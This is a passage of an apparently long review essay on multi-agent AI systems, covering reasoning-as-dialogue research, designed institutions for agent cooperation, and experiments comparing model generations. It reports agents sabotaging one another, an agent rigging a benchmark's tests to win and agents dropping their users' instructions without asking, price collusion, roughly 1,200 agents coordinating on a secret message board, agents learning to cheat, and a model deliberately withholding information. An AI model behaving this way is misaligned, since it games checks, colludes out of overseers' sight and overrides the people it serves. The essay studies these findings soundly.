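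The most informative experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. One version first learned from dialogues in which two to four characters solved Countdown puzzles together, and the other from monologue solutions to the same puzzles. The table gives each version's accuracy later in training.

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
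| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Without either kind of preparation, the Qwen model was at about 6% by step 40, so most of its early gain came from seeing worked examples of any kind. The LessWrong commentary also notes that the two Qwen versions ended up almost equally accurate. The Llama result is much better evidence for dialogue because the gap grew in that case.

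Even the Llama result has another possible explanation. In Kim and colleagues' example dialogue, one character reaches 20 and points out that the target is 32, and another offers to recalculate. The example monologue goes straight to the right answer and checks it. If the rest of the data is similar, the dialogues taught the model to notice and correct mistakes, and the monologues mostly did not. A fairer comparison would include monologues in which the speaker makes mistakes and corrects them.

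Kim and colleagues also found that the preparation helped with a very different task, telling true political headlines from false ones. But on that task they compared the dialogue version only with a model that had no preparation, so the result doesn't show that dialogue transfers better than monologue.

### A society or a style of search

Many of the behaviours that Kim and colleagues observed can also be described in less social terms. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) lists four useful habits in models' reasoning: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. It calls the resulting reasoning "search-like". A simple program that solves Countdown by trying combinations also abandons dead ends and checks its results, but few people would describe it as a society. A model that writes "Wait, that can't be right" may just be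 backtracking in language it learned from human writing.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against reading any human meaning into such phrases. A person's "aha" usually signals a sudden change in understanding, but they argue that when a model writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more word in its text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments that support this caution. In one, models did no worse on a formal reasoning task when their correct chains of thought were replaced with wrong or irrelevant ones. In another, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. These results may not hold for the newest models, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some of the critical research as based on obsolete models.

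This criticism weakens the inference from "the text reads like a debate" to "a debate produced the answer". It doesn't refute the Countdown experiment, because Kim and colleagues changed the model's internal activity and its accuracy changed. The LessWrong commentary lists three explanations that fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful, it may contain something like several reasoners who exchange ideas, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that merely looks like conversation when written down.

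Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. Evans and colleagues were less careful two months later, when they wrote that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. According to the LessWrong commentary, the statistical analysis attributes only about 20% of the advantage to social behaviours. That kind of analysis also can't prove causation. The direct interventions used much smaller models, mostly on one arithmetic game.

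The voices also lack most features of a group. They share one set of learned parameters and read the same text, so none of them can know something the others don't. They have no separate owners or lasting aims. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A system that can simulate many characters can write an argument between several of them, as a novelist can, without becoming several agents.

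It therefore seems better to describe this as a style of search that borrows the form of conversation than as "a society". This description also makes the experiments useful to people who prefer single agents. If simulating an argument improves a model's answers, a single agent can get some of the benefits of debate without the misunderstandings Yan described in teams, because the voices in one chain of thought all share the same context.

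Writing an inner dialogue in many voices does not seem to give a model much social skill either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than similar models without reasoning training, and limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores.

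### Whether an origin in groups requires a future in groups

Even if Humphrey, Tomasello, and Mercier and Sperber are all right about people, it doesn't follow that advanced AI has to be a society, because an ability that developed in a group can often work without one. Robinson Crusoe learned to count, build and plan among other people, then used those skills alone on his island. A language model is a more extreme case, since it is trained on the writing of millions of people and can then work by itself.

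Some of the reasons people need groups also apply less to machines. Nobody can master Roman inscriptions, hummingbird anatomy and a hundred other subjects, so people specialize. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that a single language model already has a broader range than any person. People also can't enlarge their brains, so for most of history they could increase their collective thinking power only by adding people or improving how they worked together, whereas AI companies can also build a bigger model.

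Agüera y Arcas and Manyika make a better argument about new knowledge. A model can learn only so much from what people have already written. Beyond that, someone has to run experiments and share the results. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to interact with the world and with people, but a weaker reason to expect many separate minds, because one system could in principle run many experiments and remember all the results.

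Groups have advantages that would remain even if individual models became extremely capable, such as working in parallel and catching each other's errors. But these advantages depend on the task and on how different the agents are. The agent that Evans and colleagues describe splits into copies of itself, which could do a lot of work in parallel but would not be very diverse. The copies would also form a team with one owner, which is quite different from a city.

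The strongest reason to expect societies of AI agents is that firms with conflicting interests will want separate agents, even if one agent could outthink any group. This reason has little to do with the nature of intelligence. Evans and colleagues are probably right that such societies will need institutions, even if they are wrong about where intelligence comes from.

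## The view that cooperation has to be designed

People can believe that societies of AI agents need institutions without having a theory of where intelligence comes from. Nick Jennings, who co-wrote the standard definition of an intelligent agent in 1995, argues for such institutions in an essay published in August 2026, after he won a research award. He contrasts cognitive intelligence, a single system's ability to reason, learn and plan, with social intelligence, which shows in how agents deal with each other. He wants the field to move on from its preoccupation with cognitive intelligence.

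Jennings argues that hardly any interesting problem involves only one agent, so he rejects the assumption that once individual systems are good enough, everything else is mostly engineering. A healthcare assistant, for example, has to deal with patients, clinicians and insurers, who have different information and goals and intend to keep making their own decisions. A very capable central system might find a good plan for all of them, but the insurer has little reason to share its files with that system, let alone let it make the insurer's decisions.

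This is a strong argument for studying how agents with different owners interact. Jennings's forecast that the next breakthrough "will not come from smarter agents" is more doubtful. He helped design automated negotiation for supply chains decades ago, but agents from different firms could rarely use such methods until language models could interpret messages from unfamiliar agents. Better individual agents are therefore a large part of why the social problems now matter. The essay also describes no experiment in which better rules achieved more than a better model.

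### Four things that cooperation can require

Dafoe and colleagues are more specific about what needs designing. Their 2020 programme lists understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates each with self-driving cars.

Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by working out what they know and want. A self-driving car, for example, has to estimate whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. Poor understanding can prevent cooperation even when nobody's interests conflict. Suppose a researcher wants to work with a colleague on a particular problem, and the colleague would happily work on that problem or another one as long as they work together. If the colleague doesn't know which problem the researcher prefers, they may end up working on different problems.

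Parties sometimes need to communicate even when they understand each other's interests perfectly. A self-driving car should be able to interpret a police officer's wave and warn the cars behind it about debris on the road. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Hunting the stag is the better choice on average only if the other hunter's chance of joining in is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Both hunters know that the stag is better for both of them, but they may settle for hares because each doubts the other. As on the narrow road, an announcement solves the problem if the other party believes it.

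Talk is less useful when interests conflict. Suppose two drivers meet at a gap wide enough for one car. If both give way, each gets 1. If only one gives way, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If both go ahead, each gets 0. Both can announce that they are going first, and each has a reason to ignore the other's announcement. But if one driver can make a binding commitment to go ahead, and the other knows this, the other does better by giving way and getting 0.5. This avoids a crash, but it also rewards whoever commits first.

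Commitments become more useful when they depend on what others do. In heavy traffic, car A may need to cross several lanes, and car B would let it in if A could guarantee that it won't stay in B's lane. Some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once enough other states have promised the same, so no state risks acting alone.

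Institutions shape the behaviour of a whole population of drivers. A city could set a congestion charge, or a navigation app could spread cars over several roads so that people arrive sooner on average. The app has to give each driver a reason to follow its advice. Drivers sent along a slow road to relieve a fast one would do better to ignore the app, so it might have to rotate who takes the slow road or pay those who do.

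Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. If Fearon is right, changing the rules should often improve results more than replacing the agents.

### Whose problem the designer is solving

A carmaker and a traffic authority can study the same junction with different aims. The carmaker takes what Dafoe and colleagues call the individual perspective, and asks how its car can get through safely and quickly. The authority takes the planner's perspective, and asks which rules would be best for everyone on the road. Each perspective needs the other, because the planner has to know what drivers want and a good driver benefits from thinking about how the junction works as a whole. The two can still lead to different recommendations, since a car that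 is very good at pushing into queues gets its owner home sooner but delays everyone else.

Dafoe and colleagues concentrate on the "horizontal" relation among principals. They take what each agent wants as given and leave the "vertical" relation between an agent and its principal mostly to alignment researchers. If alignment succeeds, a person and their agent share all their interests, which is the easiest case of cooperation. Researchers who concentrate on that pair have little reason to study bargaining, trust between strangers or binding promises, which the shop chain and its supplier need.

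This division of labour is sensible, but it means good cooperation can't make up for bad alignment. If the shop chain's agent and the supplier's agent both pursue aims their owners never gave them, being better at cooperating could help them serve each other at their owners' expense.

### Social laws

The oldest way to design an environment for agents is to forbid some actions in advance. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to societies of artificial agents in 1995, calling such rules social laws. In *Artificial Social Intelligence*, Tennenholtz and Omer Madmon give traffic regulations as an example. If everyone keeps to the same side, drivers don't need to negotiate whenever they meet. But a law can forbid too much. A ban on driving would prevent every collision, but it would also keep drivers from reaching their destinations. A good social law has to rule out harmful combinations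 of actions while leaving every agent some way to reach its goals.

For example, suppose robots serve ten stations around a loop in a warehouse and sometimes meet head-on. A law that they must always travel clockwise prevents this and still lets every robot reach every station. However, a trip to the station just behind a robot then takes nine steps instead of one, and the average trip rises from about 2.8 steps to 5. In a straight corridor, a one-way law would be useless, because a robot that reached the end could never come back. Whoever writes the law therefore has to know the layout and have a good idea of where the robots need to go.

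Laws can also treat different kinds of agents differently. Speed limits for human drivers account for slow reactions and poor visibility. Self-driving cars that exchange information could follow more complicated rules, including rules that change with the traffic. Tennenholtz and Madmon call such arrangements hybrid social laws and cite experiments in which rules that restricted only human drivers reduced congestion. Human drivers might dislike such rules even if the rules saved time overall.

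### Markets and equal budgets

A traffic law can stop robots from colliding at a charging point, but someone still has to decide which robot charges first, and an auction is one way to do that. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions and other markets for much larger populations of agents. The team is mostly from Google DeepMind and includes Joel Leibo, who also worked on the 2020 programme.

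Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. People can build such an economy on purpose or let it grow by accident, and events inside it can affect the human economy a lot or a little. They expect that, without a change of course, a very large one will grow by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. Agents that negotiate thousands of deals faster than people can follow might cause something similar outside finance.

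One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But no single company or government can decide how strong the barrier will be, because that depends on what everyone else does. A firm whose agents trade freely in ordinary money might take business from firms that accept the controls. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal faces a collective action problem of its own.

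The proposal for dividing scarce resources comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user starts with the same amount of the agents' currency, and agents bid on their users' behalf. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose Anna and Ben have 100 credits each, and their agents bid for the better of two hotel rooms. The loser gets the plain room for free. Anna values the better room at 60 credits more than the plain one, and Ben values it at 40 more. The bidding rises until Ben's agent drops out at 40. Anna then has the better room and 60 credits, and Ben has the plain room and 100 credits. Ben has no reason to envy Anna, because swapping would take 40 credits from him for a room worth exactly 40 more to him. Anna would not swap either, because she paid 40 for an upgrade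 she values at 60.

Now suppose Ben's agent is a poor negotiator and drops out at 10. Anna keeps 90 credits, and Ben would swap with her, since he would get a room worth 40 more to him and lose only 10 credits. The auction fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this weakness and also note that an auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want to use one. Equal budgets help offset unequal wealth, but they do little when some people have better agents than others, as with the agents that sold the same bike at different prices in Anthropic's market.

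Markets can also reward agents for their part in a joint result. If one agent answers a user's question with help from a second, which relied on a third, Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along the chain. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from the Kempner Institute, describes a system that Harvard researchers built for a similar purpose. Agents bid to contribute to each stage of a task, and those that help complete it earn virtual money. With a few rules and no central controller, the agents came to specialise and divide the labour. This suggests that markets can organise a team that shares a task, much as the Contract Net did. It is weaker evidence that they can organise rivals, who may gain more by cheating each other than by finishing the task.

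### Roles and whole ecosystems

The institutional alignment that Evans and colleagues propose relies on roles and procedures. They contrast it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. They compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that anyone could supervise billions of agents that way. In the courtroom they use as an example, nobody has to know each lawyer's character, as long as whoever fills the role follows the procedure.

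They also want institutions to check each other. An AI system in a labour department could look for bias in a company's hiring algorithm, and a system working for the courts could examine risk assessments by another branch of government. People would hold some of the roles. One advantage is that engineers could replace an agent with a better model without rewriting the rules.

Defining roles is not enough, however, because it also matters who fills them. A court appoints judges who know the law and removes them from cases in which they have an interest. If copies of one model fill every role, they could all have the same blind spots.

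Tennenholtz and Madmon want to align whole ecosystems of AI agents, including the companies that choose and deploy them. They point out that an agent's success can depend heavily on which other agents it meets. In one experiment, an agent built on the language model Llama rewrote documents so that a search engine would rank them higher. It scored 0.640 for raising a document's rank when the search engine also used Llama, but only 0.084 against BM25, an older ranking method that matches keywords. Testing the agent against one search engine would therefore be a poor way to predict how it does against another. Tennenholtz and Madmon treat such mismatches as a problem, but people may get more useful search results when publishers find it hard to raise the rank of their own pages.

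Their other examples include lenders whose individually fair decisions add up to an unfair market. They conclude that properties such as safety and fairness may only be well defined for the ecosystem as a whole. This goes too far, because an agent that gives away its owner's passwords is unsafe regardless of which other agents it interacts with. Their criticism of existing theory is more convincing. Game theory usually starts from a known list of moves and payoffs. But a company that deploys an agent chooses a model, its instructions, its tools and perhaps its training, and the agent's behaviour may change as it learns from others. Textbook results may therefore describe a simpler situation than the one a designer faces.

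### How large a fine has to be

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the design view with a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They think AI agents will soon be in the same position, but without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations, so well-behaved agents may lose out to the rest. They still consider it essential to train safe agents, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

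They leave open why the ten boats carried on. The crews may have missed the warning, doubted it or cared more about the catch. A better radio would help crews that missed the warning, and a trusted lookout would help those that doubted it. A fine would mainly deter crews that believed the warning but wanted to keep fishing. The warnings also need some protection against misuse, because a boat could falsely report whales to send its rivals home and keep the fish for itself.

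Suppose a boat gains 100 by fishing illegally, and patrols catch one offender in five. If the fine is *F*, an offender loses *F*/5 on average. Illegal fishing pays when *F*/5 is less than 100, so the fine has to be above 500 to make restraint the better choice. In general, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If patrols catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 1,000.

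This assumes that offenders keep their catch and that crews care only about their average profit. If patrols also confiscate the catch, an offender earns 80 on average before any fine, and a fine just above 400 is enough.

Now suppose a crew can register its boat under a new name for 20. If the patrol catches it, the crew can abandon the old name and never pay the fine. The most it can lose is the fine or the cost of a new name, whichever is smaller.

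| Arrangement | Average penalty | Average profit from illegal fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 600, crews can't change identity | 120 | −20 |
| Fine of 600, new identity costs 20 | 4 | 96 |
| Fine of 5,000, new identity costs 20 | 4 | 96 |
| Harbour keeps a deposit of 600 if it catches the boat | 120 | −20 |

When crews can easily change identities, a larger fine makes no difference because nobody pays it. A deposit works because the harbour already has the money. Honest crews get theirs back, but a newcomer who can't raise 600 can't fish at all. A good reputation can serve the same purpose, which is why Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a kind of collateral. If a trusted boat earns 10 more per trip than an unknown one, its reputation is worth more than 500 only if the crew expects to make more than 50 further trips.

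Software makes new identities very easy to create, since an agent can split into copies. If one copy breaks a rule and its owner deletes it, fining the remaining copy may achieve nothing. This limits Evans and colleagues' claim that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. The claim may hold for the daily work of a court, but whoever enforces the judgment has to know who the parties are.

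The most promising solution is to make a person or company responsible for paying each agent's fines. Tomašev and colleagues suggest agent registration, credentials and monitoring, although they propose these mainly to protect local markets from outside interference. Registration would stop owners from escaping fines by deleting an agent, but they could still run agents through a company with no money.

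### When better cooperation harms other people

The ten boats could also learn to cooperate by warning each other about patrols, sharing the cost of new identities and keeping other boats away from the best fishing grounds. Dafoe and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Criminals use anonymous markets and reputation systems to trade with people they have no other reason to trust. Bidders can rig an auction by agreeing on prices, and pricing programs may keep prices high without any explicit agreement.

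Many of the skills agents need to cooperate can also be used for coercion. An agent that understands a partner's needs can find a rival's weaknesses, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. To communicate well when interests partly conflict, an agent has to sound honest and recognise deception, both of which it would also need to lie well.

Developers may find it hard to train one kind of skill without the other, partly because cooperation often depends on coercion. The fine in the fishing example is a threat, and contracts work largely because courts can punish whoever breaks them. Competition between groups is also one of the best ways to teach teamwork within them.

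Dafoe and colleagues reply that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill probably do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while any harm to outsiders is a side effect. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, just as two chess players who both take lessons stay about equally matched. They also see a long trend towards larger and more inclusive cooperation, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

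The chess comparison holds only if both players get lessons. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, so the benefits may go mainly to people with the best assistants. Dafoe and colleagues' other example of cancelling out, nuclear deterrence, is less reassuring because a single failure could outweigh decades of success. The historical trend is also ambiguous, because many large states grew by conquering their neighbours. The hypothesis is much less plausible when one group gets far ahead than when everyone's skill improves together.

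A better reply is to choose which skills and tools to develop. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring agreements that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, over devices that let one party bind itself alone, since threats don't require consent. Trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what a sensor recorded should also help honest agents more than dishonest ones. An ordinary message channel is relatively safe, since an agent can ignore it if listening does more harm than good. These distinctions are imperfect, since a cartel also needs its members' consent, but they still give designers a basis for choosing.

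*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests that cooperating AI systems could restrain one that seeks power or has harmful aims. This would work only if most of the systems were trustworthy, and the ability to cooperate could also help untrustworthy systems act together against people. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave research on cooperative AI their highest rating for importance and for how neglected it is, but their lowest for how easily researchers could make progress.

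### Rules for agents that can come and go

Designed rules work best in closed systems, where one organisation decides who may enter and can inspect every agent. The warehouse owner can program all the robots to travel clockwise. Dafoe and colleagues note that researchers typically build social laws into agents before the system runs, which is impossible if strangers can join at any time with their own software. Tomašev and colleagues warn that older coordination methods may not suit a huge open population, because they were designed for small groups, or for agents that a designer could train or inspect.

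Companies may therefore solve only the easier half of the problem. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If the shop chain's agent runs on one platform and its supplier's agent runs on another, a deal could go wrong even if each agent follows its own platform's rules.

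Strict rules have drawbacks even inside a closed system. Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus*, an essay about organising groups of agents, warns that agents under too much structure stop trading and making decisions. It also objects to central planning, because much of the knowledge a task requires is available only to the agents closest to the work. A central coordinator helps when a task divides naturally into parts, but otherwise it adds overhead and confusion. Cognition's early trouble with its managing agents is consistent with this.

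One reply is that cooperation can be designed without central control. An auctioneer, for example, can set the rules of bidding without knowing what anything is worth to the bidders. Tomašev and colleagues mention a traffic study in which planners directly controlled most of the vehicles but could not find a scheme that both gave individuals a reason to take part and withstood competition. In that case, the best overall result required decentralised competition.

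Designers can also start with rules that have already worked. In early file-sharing networks, some users refused to share with people who shared nothing in return. Developers could later build the same principle into the software by giving slower service to users who contributed little. Dafoe and colleagues use this case to show how an institution can begin through trial and error and become formal later. This approach suits open systems because nobody has to foresee every kind of agent that will join. The drawback is that errors along the way would do much more harm in a payment system than in a network for sharing music.

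An open system can set conditions at a few important points and leave the rest alone. For agents, those points could be registration, payments and contracts, and an agent that refused the conditions could still exchange messages. This would work only if platforms recognised each other's registrations and penalties, since an agent banned from one market could otherwise move to another. Baronchelli argues that different institutions should hold different powers, as they do in existing markets, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

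## Do more capable models work together better?

A sceptic of designed rules can reply that better models will make most of them unnecessary, because groups of agents will cooperate better with each new generation. Researchers have run groups of agents on models of different strength and compared teams with single agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the widest set of group experiments. It covers only Anthropic's own models, which come in lines called Sonnet, Opus and, at the top of the range, Mythos.

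### Finding flaws and building a game

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions, and each had its own virtual computer. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on a part of the code chosen in advance.

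Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 10 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, which the independent agents were restricted to. Within the core code, the group found about 5 per million, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable there.

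Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to look, which independent agents could also do. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a good reason to use both methods. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future. A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, so the choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the forum.

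When agents look for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' search. Writing a large program together is harder because the parts have to fit. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, others were given a list of teams to form, and in others one agent acted as chief executive. All three setups produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human could play at. The instructions made little difference, which is weak evidence against the view that cooperation has to be designed, although a list of teams is a much weaker institution than a market or a court.

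The models differed more in how their agents combined their work. A proposed change counts only once someone merges it into the shared program. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a steeply falling share of their changes as the groups grew. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, often because two changes conflicted and the agents gave up on both. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

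Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models, but it belongs to a less powerful line than Mythos Preview, so the ability to share work doesn't simply increase with general capability. The share of merged changes is also an imperfect measure of teamwork, because eighty agents could each work alone on a separate part of a game, merge every change, and still produce an incoherent game.

### When every agent has the same idea

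Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They then ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

This is harmless until the agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. Those with no other way to coordinate soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The trick might help a single agent, but it's disastrous if they all use it. A very clever agent might foresee this, but a limit of one request a minute would fix the problem even if no agent did.

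In 1986, Rosenschein and colleagues hoped that agents who know they reason alike would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated version of the game with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy, but it had them all defect at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

The agents cooperated much better as sellers, but their cooperation amounted to collusion. Three to eight agents with identical costs competed on price, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board.

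### Whom to believe

The newest models look better in two experiments on trust. In one, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent. The scouts' reports overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts the honest ones. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better on every version Anthropic tried.

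The other experiment is what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four interviewers have to choose between two candidates. They all know the same two strengths of candidate A, and each also knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. Each interviewer sees A ahead by two to one, but all the facts together put B ahead by four to two. The group gets this right only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

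In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed such choices and then voted, in 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Human groups make the same mistake, and tend to talk about what everyone already knows.

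A model does well in the first experiment by being suspicious and in the second by listening to a lone dissenter, so simply making a model more sceptical would improve its first result and worsen its second. This makes it more impressive that Mythos 5 did well on both.

### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Over four hours, they kept finding that someone had undone their work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed this was deliberate and began to sabotage each other.

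The outcome depended heavily on the model. Each model played 120 runs. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting out the others or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing, repaired the damage and asked for a person to step in. But a truce didn't always mean a peaceful run, because agents on Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview sometimes won by force before relenting. A more capable agent can do that damage faster.

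A truce may also leave the agents' users worse off. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The agents had invented a small institution for themselves, but the two losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without first asking those users.

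### Whether cooperation comes with capability

Anthropic's results don't fully support its conclusion that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge" from stronger intelligence, or from aligning each agent separately. Someone who expects social skill to improve as individual models do can point out that Mythos 5 did well at spotting lies, pooling facts and making peace, and that a similar improvement in the next model would leave few of these problems.

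Agents have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work independently on a security test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) summarises a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents took on distinct roles without being told to. They solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems before some of them discovered how to cheat.

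The design side can reply that the gains are uneven. Even Mythos 5 groups failed about 15% of the time on choices that a single agent almost always gets right, and every model's first response to a conflict was sabotage. The study also compares finished models, which differ in training as well as general ability. If Mythos 5 makes peace because it was trained to deal with other agents, its success is evidence for design. Both sides can cite Mythos 5 as evidence until someone separates the two causes. The experiments show that coordination has improved along with capability in Anthropic's models, but not enough to be reliable.

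Tests of other companies' models have produced mixed results. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the information for 32 easy tasks between two copies of a model and compared their results with those of one copy that had all of it. The weakest of the 11 models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone. The gap shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best did somewhat worse in pairs. The gap was largest on spatial tasks such as finding a route, where two agents may count squares from different corners of the map and one misread step ruins every step after it.

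The failures came mostly from how the agents talked to each other. Agents stated facts that neither of them had, didn't ask for information they lacked, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Adding a few sentences of instructions about these four mistakes closed a substantial part of the gap, so Sun and colleagues doubt that poor reasoning caused the failures.

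The strongest evidence against a simple link between capability and cooperation comes from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sharing information, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfect group would. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

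Across the eight models, the correlation between capability and group performance was 0.16, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, it's hard to see why o3 would do so much worse than o3-mini if general ability were enough for good group performance.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, so it understood the game, but it reached 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. They interpret this as withholding information, and some of the models' written reasoning contains explicit decisions to hold back. Withholding can't explain all the results, though. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests. An agent that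 was deliberately withholding should have refused in both cases, so some agents may have received more requests than they could handle.

Simple changes to the rules helped a lot. A small bonus for sharing improved results for the models that had held back, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of those that struggled with the mechanics. This is good evidence for the design view, at least for these models, all from 2025 or earlier.

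The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differ. In Sun and colleagues' tasks, neither agent can finish without the other, while in Yadav and colleagues' game, the helper gains nothing. More capable models may be better at exchanging information when they need to, but their willingness to help when they gain nothing depends more on how developers trained them.

In *CooperBench*, a software engineering benchmark, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to each add a different feature to the same program and let them message each other at any time. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of 652 tasks, around half the rate of a single agent building both features. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents broke promises, ignored direct questions and misjudged what their partners were doing.

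Khatua and colleagues call for research to shift from individual capability to social intelligence. They may have underestimated the next models, since the newer models in Anthropic's game experiment merged most of their changes. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since models with more parameters did not consistently coordinate better in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026). Agents in that study also found it easier to finish something a partner had started than to act at the same moment as the partner.

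### When several agents beat one

Two agents that work together poorly may still be worth using if the task is big enough. Kim, Gu and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone or in small teams. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In others, they reported to a coordinator, talked freely with each other, or did both.

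The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did.

| Type of task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
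| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so the best financial teams succeeded 63% of the time instead of 35%. The overall average change was −0.3%, which is almost useless to a developer because results vary so much between tasks.

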